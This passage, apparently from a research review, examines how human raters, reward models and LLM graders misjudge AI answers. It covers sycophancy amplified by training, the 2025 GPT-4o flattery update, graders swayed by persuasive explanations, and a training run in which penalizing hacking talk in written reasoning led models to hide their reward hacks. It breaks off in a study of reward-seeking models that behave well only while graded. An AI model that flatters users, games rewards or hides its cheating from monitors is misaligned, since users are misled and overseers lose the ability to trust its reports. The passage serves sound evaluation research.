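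The factor p(1 − p) explains why some models are safer than others. If the starting policy agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same gap with β = 0.1 raises agreement to about 7%. If it never agrees, agreement stays at zero.

When optimization is strong, the average gap can wrongly predict whether sycophancy rises or falls, because the weights grow exponentially with reward. Suppose correcting answers all score 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0.8 and the other 5% score 3. Agreeing answers average 0.91, so weak optimization (β = 5) slightly reduces agreement, from 30% to 29.7%. But agreement rises to 33% with β = 1 and to 98% with β = 0.25, as the policy concentrates on the few agreeing answers that score 3.

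The gap also doesn't simply reflect which answer wins the most comparisons. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Suppose that in nine of ten comparisons 55% of raters favor the agreeing answer, and in the tenth 95% favor the correction. The average log-odds are −0.11, so the learned reward favors correction even though agreement won nine comparisons. A few flagrant cases of agreement that nearly every rater rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

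Shapira and colleagues then looked for these gaps in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Increasing n in best-of-n selection made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. Although correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, a policy trained with reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic overall than the policy it started from.

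They attribute the gaps to the raters, since optimization can only amplify a preference that the reward already contains. This assumes that the reward model reflects its raters faithfully, as it would with unlimited data and capacity. But real reward models also introduce preferences that didn't come from their raters, as the results on jargon and length suggest, and the experiment measured only the reward models' scores, not what raters would have chosen on the same prompts. For any particular prompt in that 30% to 40%, the error could come from either the raters or the reward model.

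### Sycophancy from a reward for correctness

A policy can become sycophantic even when the judge makes no mistakes. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived a more general version of the covariance result, which is an equation George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. For any trait that can be determined from an answer, the change in its average level over a training step equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which that step multiplies each answer's probability. A trait can therefore spread merely because it tends to occur in rewarded answers, much as foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears.

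In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Prompts mentioned an answer that another person had suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were no suggestions in training, changing the suggestion in the test had almost no effect on the model's final answers.

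With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as likely to be right as a random guess. The model was probably too small to do the sums reliably when it had to reply with a single letter, so following the suggestion was a sensible strategy during training, although the suggestion was worthless in the test. Real users are often right too, so a policy may learn to defer to them even when the rewards are accurate.

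The equation accounts for changes after they happen but doesn't forecast them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a related aim. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### When the judge is a language model

Developers also ask language models to grade answers directly, without training a reward model on human choices. In a comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three such graders, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Graders can also abandon their verdicts under pressure. When Wu pressed 13 language models to abandon a choice they had just made, the median model did so 91% of the time.

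Such failures may occur even when the grader has picked up the relevant cue. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) divides the judge's side of Brunswik's lens into two steps, in which a model first encodes a text's cues in its internal states and then turns those states into an answer. Researchers have to infer a human judge's use of cues from the verdicts, but they can train a probe on a language model's internal states and compare what it recovers with the model's answers.

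Laubrock did this for six open models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. One task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them in reverse. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity, d′, by 0.34 on average. d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between a judge's average evidence for the two kinds of text, so a d′ of zero means the judge can't tell them apart.

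Post-training helped on another task, judging whether statements with and without a negation were true. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several models didn't use it in their answers until they were post-trained.

For two of the models, developers had released a version from each stage of post-training. In these, the loss of sensitivity on authorship occurred while the models were learning to imitate example dialogues, before they were trained on preferences, so it isn't evidence against approval training in particular. Laubrock also found that a small amount of data can change how a model uses what it represents. Adding 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

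Models can also have a cue without using it when sources conflict. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had a better record of being right. Each model was asked which source was more reliable and, in a separate conversation, which claim to support. The researchers then swapped the two sources' records, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the choices changed.

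| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in choices after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All four models could identify the cue, but its influence ranged from none to total. GPT-5.4 responded much more to whether reports came from independent observations, which moved its choices by 70 points. These disputes had no settled answer, so the figures don't measure accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the disputes, all four models were right at least 96% of the time. People choosing a grader therefore need to change the cue and see whether the grade changes, because asking the model whether it recognizes the cue doesn't show how much the cue affects its grades.

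### Paid raters and users

Chatbot companies also collect ratings from users. A paid rater typically compares two answers, follows written guidelines and has no personal stake in the question. A user who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button usually judges a single answer to their own question, which they perhaps asked because they didn't know the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who label answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards than independent raters do, because an answer that agrees with the prompt also agrees with the person judging it.

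The best-known deployed case fits this conjecture. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. On May 2, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

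The covariance formula shows how adding a reward can have this effect. If a developer adds k times a user-based reward to the main one, the combined score gap between agreeing and correcting answers is the main reward's gap plus k times the user reward's gap. Suppose the main reward scores agreement with false beliefs 0.3 lower than correction, and the user reward scores it 0.5 higher. The combined gap is then −0.3 + 0.5k, so weak optimization reduces sycophancy if k is below 0.6 and increases it if k is above 0.6.

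The numbers in this example are invented, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the user ratings from the other changes in the update. OpenAI reported that the standard evaluations looked good, though none of those it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and later said this was the wrong call.

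## Do cues stay valid on harder and unfamiliar questions?

Developers can test a judge only on questions whose answers they can check, but they then rely on it for other questions, which are often harder or from another field. On those questions, the model may get fewer answers right even if the judge is as good as before. A cue may also track correctness less closely, as when long answers reflect care in one field but padding in another. Or the cue may be as informative as before but the judge can't interpret it, as when an evaluator has a whole proof but can't follow it.

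More training might help a judge who can't interpret a cue, but it won't help much if the cue no longer tracks correctness. If the model is only getting more questions wrong, there may be no problem with the judge to fix.

### When fewer answers are right

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right, the judge accepts 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so 88% of the accepted answers are right. If only 20 are right, a judge accepting at the same rates accepts 18 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted answers are right.

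| Right answers, of 100 | Right and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Achievement (r_a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 | 10 | 88% | .42 |
| 50 | 45 | 25 | 64% | .44 |
| 20 | 18 | 40 | 31% | .32 |

This judge's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Odds of 4 to 1 become 7.2 to 1 (about 88%), but odds of 1 to 4 become only 0.45 to 1 (about 31%). For 88% of accepted answers to be right in the harder domain, the judge would have to cut its false positive rate from 50% to about 3% while still accepting 90% of the right answers.

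The developer could also add judges. If six such judges made independent mistakes and the developer kept only the answers that all six accepted, about 89% of those would be right, but the developer would discard almost half of the right answers. In practice, judges who trust the same cues tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain in accuracy would be smaller.

A low share of right answers doesn't by itself push training in the wrong direction. Keeping only the accepted answers as training examples still raises the share of right ones from 20% to 31%. The danger is greater for people who treat approval as a guarantee that an answer is right because approval worked well on easier questions.

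High accuracy can also hide a useless judge. If a model gets 98% of questions right and the judge accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers, then 98% of the accepted answers are right. The judge hasn't improved accuracy at all, but nobody would notice until the model got questions it often answers wrong.

### Confident wording and long explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell which answers to trust. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a broad test of school, university and professional knowledge, and the short-answer questions came from a trivia collection. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence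 from the probabilities it assigned to possible replies.

They measured calibration error and discrimination. For calibration error, they grouped the estimates into bands and averaged the gap between the stated probability and the actual share of right answers, so zero is perfect. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores .5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

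| | Model's own confidence | People, usual wording | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | .104 | .264 | .150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | .154 | .291 | .225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | .141 | .165 | .111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | .751 | .589 | .694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | .746 | .602 | .652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o mini | .781 | .593 | .689 |

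With the usual wording, people overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models had much better information about their own reliability, but that wording conveyed little of it.

The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 85% right in a larger trivia sample but only 63% in the experiment, so participants who expected its ordinary performance would have been too optimistic. But the choice of questions can't explain all of the overestimate, because people's calibration error was largest for PaLM 2, which did about equally well on the full test and the selected questions (51% and 50%). It also doesn't explain the poor discrimination, which doesn't depend on how many answers are right.

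Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with 9 for replies that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Across the three models, discrimination was .54 with long explanations and .57 with no explanation. In lens model terms, length had positive utilization but almost no validity.

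The last column of the table shows the effect of wording that matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. They then kept only the estimates for which the phrase matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to .65 and "sure" a confidence above .75. This only simulates a chatbot that reports its confidence accurately, and the researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the GPT-3.5 figures were .203 for calibration error and .649 for discrimination, still better than with the usual wording.

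Knowing when to doubt an answer didn't help participants find a better one. When they changed a model's multiple-choice answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

### Errors that people overlooked in earlier models

In an older experiment, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) told models to respond either authoritatively or cautiously, and compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers apparently had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

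The crowdworkers also missed a cue that would have helped. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers with complex language, but the crowdworkers' error reports hardly varied with complexity. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at .68, though this doesn't prove that an assertive tone raised the ratings, because good answers may also seem more assertive.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied how such errors vary with difficulty. They tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. Early models often gave no usable answer when a question was too hard. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions answered more questions correctly, but also replaced many of the non-answers with plausible wrong answers.

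Participants then judged whether answers were correct. They recognized that some questions were hard but did not reject more answers to them. Wrong answers that people accepted were reasonably rare only for easy additions and for anagrams across a wider range of difficulty. Even a hard anagram is easy to check, because the judge only has to compare the letters. This fits Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. However, most participants weren't experts, and the newest models dated from 2023.

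Later models make far fewer mistakes, but they kept getting some easy questions wrong for longer than one might expect. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from several simple tests and found that almost every leading model of the time still made some errors on almost every test. By late 2026 the best models were reliable enough that their more interesting mistakes were in expert work.

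### Proofs that few people can check

In early 2025, language models did about as well as top human competitors in mathematics contests where only a numerical answer counts. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested eleven models on that year's USA Math Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Most scored below 5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%. Of 168 solutions from the weaker models, only one received full marks.

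A tidy solution that ends in a boxed answer is easy to grade against a key, but it is a poor cue to correctness in a proof contest, where one false step can invalidate a convincing argument. *MathArena* (2025) reports that some models had learned the format so thoroughly that they put entire proofs in boxes, though this was less common by that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad.

A reader without the right training can't tell which step of a proof fails, and the judge models of early 2025 weren't much help. *Proof or Bluff?* reports that one couldn't grade the proofs reliably even with the grading scheme and a correct solution.

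Within about a year, the 2025 results were no longer a guide to how often a leading model's proof is wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, with people reviewing all the grades, and 74% on research-level questions with a final answer. AI agents have since solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and some of these proofs exist in a form that a computer can check step by step.

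One weakness reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* does persist from the period Zhou and colleagues studied. When asked to prove a false statement, models still often claim to have a proof. A false statement has no correct proof, so every one the judge accepts is an error, however accurate the model is on true statements. People working on open questions often don't know which statements are false, so they can't tell when they are facing this problem.

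### When the answer key is wrong

Judges can also reject right answers, and such rejections make up a larger share of their mistakes as models improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and software tools, solved 49. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* reported that models could not solve most of its research-level problems.

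Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had made several more errors. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these mistakes, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case.

As a model improves, a larger share of the answers marked wrong are actually right. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 4% of problems, and that a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key. If a model gets half of the problems right, only about 4% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If it gets 98% right, about two thirds of them are. A developer who trains a strong model on such a key would penalize more right answers than wrong ones. It makes sense to recheck the key whenever a strong model disagrees with it, though this takes time from the few people who can do it.

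Faulty answer keys also occur outside physics. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found that bad labels or bad questions accounted for most of the models' apparent errors on more than half of the original tests.

The remaining real errors also became harder to spot. Two weaker models in TheoPhysEval applied formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional problem, which an expert would probably notice. Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler errors. On one problem, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data the problem specified. A reader who knew the paper might recognize those data and be reassured.

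*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that numerical agreement doesn't establish that an analytical argument is valid, because the assumptions may be wrong or a step may be missing. A judge who sees only the final number can't check for either problem.

### Reward models and graders on unfamiliar material

A reward model can face unfamiliar prompts, unfamiliar answers, or both. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers, and reward models often disagreed with people about the rewritten versions. Laubrock gave a model extra training on news texts, which made it worse at judging chat messages.

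Accuracy figures can make such a loss look smaller than it is. Developers usually report how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. If correctness and the model's scores are jointly normal with correlation r, this happens with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which is 69% for a correlation of .55 and 57% for a correlation of .21. A developer who saw accuracy fall by about 12 points on a new kind of question might not worry much. But by the earlier best-of-n formula, the gain in correctness from choosing among 16 answers would fall from 0.97 to 0.37 standard deviations, a loss of more than 60%.

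Proof graders have the same problem with new material. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts. The two sets of scores correlated at .87 across 170 internal systems, somewhat less than across 14 public models. The correlation is still high, but it compares systems' overall scores, and averaging hides mistakes on single proofs. If the grader's errors on single proofs are independent with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation falls to 0.26 points for an average over 60 proofs. Reinforcement learning rewards single answers, so this averaging helps it little. The paper recommends that people check individual grades.

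*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that grading results depended on the model doing the grading, the context it had, the marking scheme and the wording of the request. A setup that works on one set of proofs may need to be tested again on another.

Human checks may help most on unfamiliar material. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), AI systems carried out social science studies with or without a workflow that included human checkpoints. The workflow improved reliability most on a historical data set with unusual conventions and little published literature, and less on well-known health data. Even with the checkpoints, many studies failed to justify their causal conclusions.

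### When a judge's intuition deserves trust

An expert who can't verify every step of an answer may still reliably sense that something is wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out when to trust such intuitions. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment and Klein the successes of experts such as firefighters, and they were surprised by how much they agreed.

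They name two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units met both conditions. Some could recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Long-range political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition, and experts at it have done no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

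Programming meets both conditions fairly well when judging whether a program runs, since the programmer can soon find out. It meets them less well for security flaws, which can stay hidden for years. Proofs and physics calculations follow strict rules, but feedback can be slow. The mistakes in the TheoPhysEval solutions were found only when a model's answers differed from them. Medicine is fairly regular too, and a doctor can often follow up with a patient, but a paid rater who grades a chatbot's medical advice usually doesn't learn what happened to anyone who followed it.

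Raters get some feedback if their employer checks how often they agree with one another, but it can teach them the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them himself. Raters who all favor confident answers could likewise confirm each other's mistakes.

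Karelaia and Hogarth found that telling judges how each case turned out brought no gain. This may not conflict with the importance of feedback, because most of their studies were laboratory tasks, and people may need much longer to learn from individual outcomes, especially when the cues are weak. Telling raters which cues are valid in a new domain may be quicker, if those cues are known.

Skill at one task may also not carry over to a related one. For example, auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at recognizing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can't detect this limit from how confident they feel, because confidence often reflects the consistency of the information rather than its quality. A long explanation that repeats the same weak point can therefore make a judge more confident, much as longer explanations did in the experiment by Steyvers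 and colleagues.

### Contradictions are a more portable cue

Some cues don't depend much on the subject. If an answer contradicts itself, at least one of its statements is false, and a reader may notice the contradiction without knowing which one. Readers can also catch some arithmetic slips without knowing much about the subject. For example, anyone can add up the children's pictures in the solution that fooled Wang's judge.

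Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 308 people to study contradictions in AI answers. Participants answered hard factual questions with the help of a fictional AI system that was right half the time. One of its wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures it gave work out to about half.

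Participants agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself. The AI systems had produced the contradictions and the researchers added none, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

None of the right answers contained a contradiction, but about a quarter of the explanations shown with wrong answers did. For answers with explanations, the cue's validity was −.38. Participants could have rejected every self-contradictory answer without rejecting any right ones, but they accepted most of them, so they either missed the contradictions or didn't take them seriously enough. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions for users.

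Inconsistency is a much less useful cue when it is absent. Three quarters of the wrong explanations were consistent, so consistency raised the odds that an answer was right only from even to about 1.3 to 1. Kim and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to tasks such as writing, where there is no single right answer. A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate, as Wen and colleagues' reading policy did when it learned to defend the same wrong option throughout.

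## Do cues stay valid when answers are built to persuade?

A judge who moves from contest problems to research physics may find that familiar cues no longer work. But the physics problems don't change in response to the judge, so the judge can check some answers, learn which cues hold up, and keep using them. This is harder under adversarial pressure, where the source of an answer gains from approval whether or not the answer is right, and adapts to whatever wins approval. The source needn't intend to deceive anyone. A salesperson adapts by watching customers, and a policy adapts because training reinforces whatever scored well. Either source may learn to produce a cue soon after the judge has learned to trust it, which can make the cue less valid or even turn it into a sign that the answer is wrong.

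### More evidence, less of it accurate

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI concern politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared participants' agreement with a position, rated on a 100-point scale, with that of a control group that had no such conversation. They also used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the persuading models. Its ratings correlated at .84 with those of professional fact-checkers, and 81% of the claims counted as accurate.

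In one training method, best-of-n selection, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's opinion, then used it to choose among at least 12 replies at each turn. For Llama models with only basic chat training, this raised the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points in persuasion, perhaps because their replies varied less, leaving less to select from.

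Prompting had larger effects on accuracy. The most persuasive of eight strategies, loading the conversation with facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that simply asked the model to be persuasive. But when GPT-4o used this strategy, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The same trade-off appeared between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's own post-training. The version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

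Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Participants apparently responded to the amount of evidence, and when models supplied more evidence, more of it was inaccurate.

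In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. This is roughly 15.5 accurate and 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 4.7 and 0.9. Someone who judged by the amount of evidence would therefore have favored conversations with about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

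Political positions can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so this experiment couldn't show whether people ended up with more or fewer correct beliefs. Researchers need questions with known answers to test that.

### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. Participants answered every question and rated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor". In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, true or false. The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record, and the fifth tested how much participants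 trusted the advisor.

The third experiment had 420 participants, all students. They had answered the last question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model advising them always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer after talking with the model.

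| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record did not reliably change how easily participants were persuaded. Those who had just heard four false arguments, two of them against their own confident and correct answers, were about as easy to persuade as those who had heard four true ones.

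With feedback they did learn, which protected them from the advisor that was always wrong. But it left them more exposed to the advisor that had always been right, which talked two thirds of them out of a correct answer. A good track record is a valid cue only while the source keeps behaving as it did before. People would place the same trust in a source that was accurate on questions they could check and careless or dishonest on the rest.

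People could also rely on an advisor they considered unreliable. In the first experiment, participants who had learned that the advisor was wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. On the last question, which they felt unsure about, 61% of them adopted its answer anyway. A developer who asks raters whether they trust a model may therefore learn little about how they will grade it.

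The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants arguing for assigned answers. All decision-makers got feedback. Over all conversations, they ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65%. In the last conversation, GPT-5 succeeded 55% of the time with a record of two right out of four and 90% of the time with a perfect record. The rates for human advisors were 45% and 51%, a difference that could be chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisors often explained even correct answers badly and so got less credit for having been right.

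Participants in these experiments earned nothing for a correct answer, and each had only five short conversations. Paid raters may try harder, but a rater without an answer key is like the participants who got no feedback.

### Plausible explanations and model judges

Language models that act as judges can be swayed even by explanations that weren't written to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models that can read images judged answers to questions about charts, medical images and other pictures. Each answer stayed the same, and only the explanation that came with it varied. On average, the judges accepted 57.6% of wrong answers without an explanation, 70.3% with a short justification and 71.4% with step-by-step reasoning. Arguments written with dozens of deliberate persuasion techniques did no better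 than the short justification, at 70.1%.

The judges also accepted more right answers, about 87–88% instead of 77%. Their average d′, which measures how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, didn't clearly change, so the explanations mainly made them more lenient.

The harm from this depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. If every answer comes with an explanation and the developer only picks the best one, a general rise in leniency has little effect on the choice. If only some answers have explanations, having one makes an answer more likely to be approved, so training will favor giving explanations whether or not the answer is right. In either case, a developer who treats acceptance as a guarantee of correctness is worse off. The developer could easily miss the problem by looking at overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points while the false positive rate rose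 by about 13.

The content of the explanations affected the judges' decisions. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. Two of the six commercial judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, so not all judges share the weakness.

Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. Cai and colleagues assembled a set of easy questions, 93% of which the judges could answer correctly on their own. The judges rejected 84% of wrong answers when there was no explanation, but only 77% when there was a persuasive one. Making judges answer the question before seeing the proposed answer raised the rejection of wrong answers on the main set of questions by 13% in relative terms. From a base of about 30%, that is a gain of only about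 four points, roughly a third of the drop the explanations had caused. Telling judges to decide conservatively helped about twice as much on average, but its effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one judge to a loss of 1.0 for another.

### When the source can argue back

A judge in a conversation may also have to defend its verdict. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs, then asked them to reconsider. A neutral request changed none of the 200 verdicts, but 49% changed when the request included an argument for the rejected answer, and 74% changed when it cited disagreement from experts. These appeals to authority lowered the judges' agreement with human preferences from 67% to 48%.

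Since every challenge favored the rejected answer, this test couldn't show whether the judges were following the challenger or just abandoning their verdicts when challenged. Dutta and Moharir ran a second test, in which the challenge named one of the two answers regardless of what the judge had chosen. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, with no net movement toward the named answer. The reported rates imply that judges reversed themselves about 18% of the time when the challenge named the other answer, and about 21% when it named the one they had already picked. Agreement with human preferences fell by at most 3.3 points. It is unclear why challenges that named the other answer changed verdicts so much less often than in the first test.

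The second result suggests that challenges can make these judges change their verdicts without pushing them in a particular direction. A source that can choose when to object still benefits. If it disputes only unfavorable verdicts, about 18% of them become favorable, and it loses none of the favorable ones. In ordinary training the policy can't do this, because the reward model scores each answer once. But a user who argues with a grading tool can, and an agent that can reply to its reviewer may be able to as well. GPT-4o and its smaller version are old models by now, though the 13 models that Wu pressed to abandon a choice did so even more often.

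### A ranking and the model tuned for it

Public rankings give developers a reason to seek approval from thousands of strangers. Chatbot Arena, which supplied comparisons for one of Wen and colleagues' reward models, ranks models by users' votes. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score that put its Maverick model in second place. Meta had earned that score with an experimental version tuned for human preference, not the version it released. The organization behind the ranking said Meta should have made this clearer. The released version later entered the ranking in 32nd place.

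The site also publishes a ranking adjusted for style. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Here style means length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, and γ measures how much voters reward it. The scores r are what remains after accounting for the effect of style on votes. On the adjusted ranking, the experimental Maverick came fifth.

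So length and formatting accounted for some of its success, but it was still far above the released version after the adjustment. The remaining gap may come partly from cues that the formula doesn't measure, such as a chatty or enthusiastic tone, and partly from real differences between the two versions. Such an adjustment can correct only for cues that someone thought to measure, so a developer who tunes a model for votes can still gain from the rest.

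### Penalizing the sign of a shortcut

Sources can gain by removing cues that judges dislike, as well as by adding ones they like. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and when they cheat on a task they often mention it there, so the reasoning is a good place to look for cheating.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning,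 mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

Suppose that at first 100 of 1,000 solutions involve a hack, and that honest solutions never mention one. About 11 of the 911 solutions that don't mention a hack are then hacks, or 1.2%. If hacks become 26% more common and 36.4% of them go unmentioned, about 46 of 920 are hacks, or 5.0%. Reasoning that doesn't mention a hack is now a much weaker sign of an honest solution. A developer who counted suspicious words, however, would think that cheating had fallen by more than half.

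### Is good behavior still a cue?

Developers also judge models by how they behave in tests, but a model that keeps its promises there may not keep them elsewhere. A reward-seeking model, which does whatever it believes the grader rewards, will behave well in tests as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents written in the style of news articles or academic papers. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task in which they first had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and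 then couldn't finish without it.

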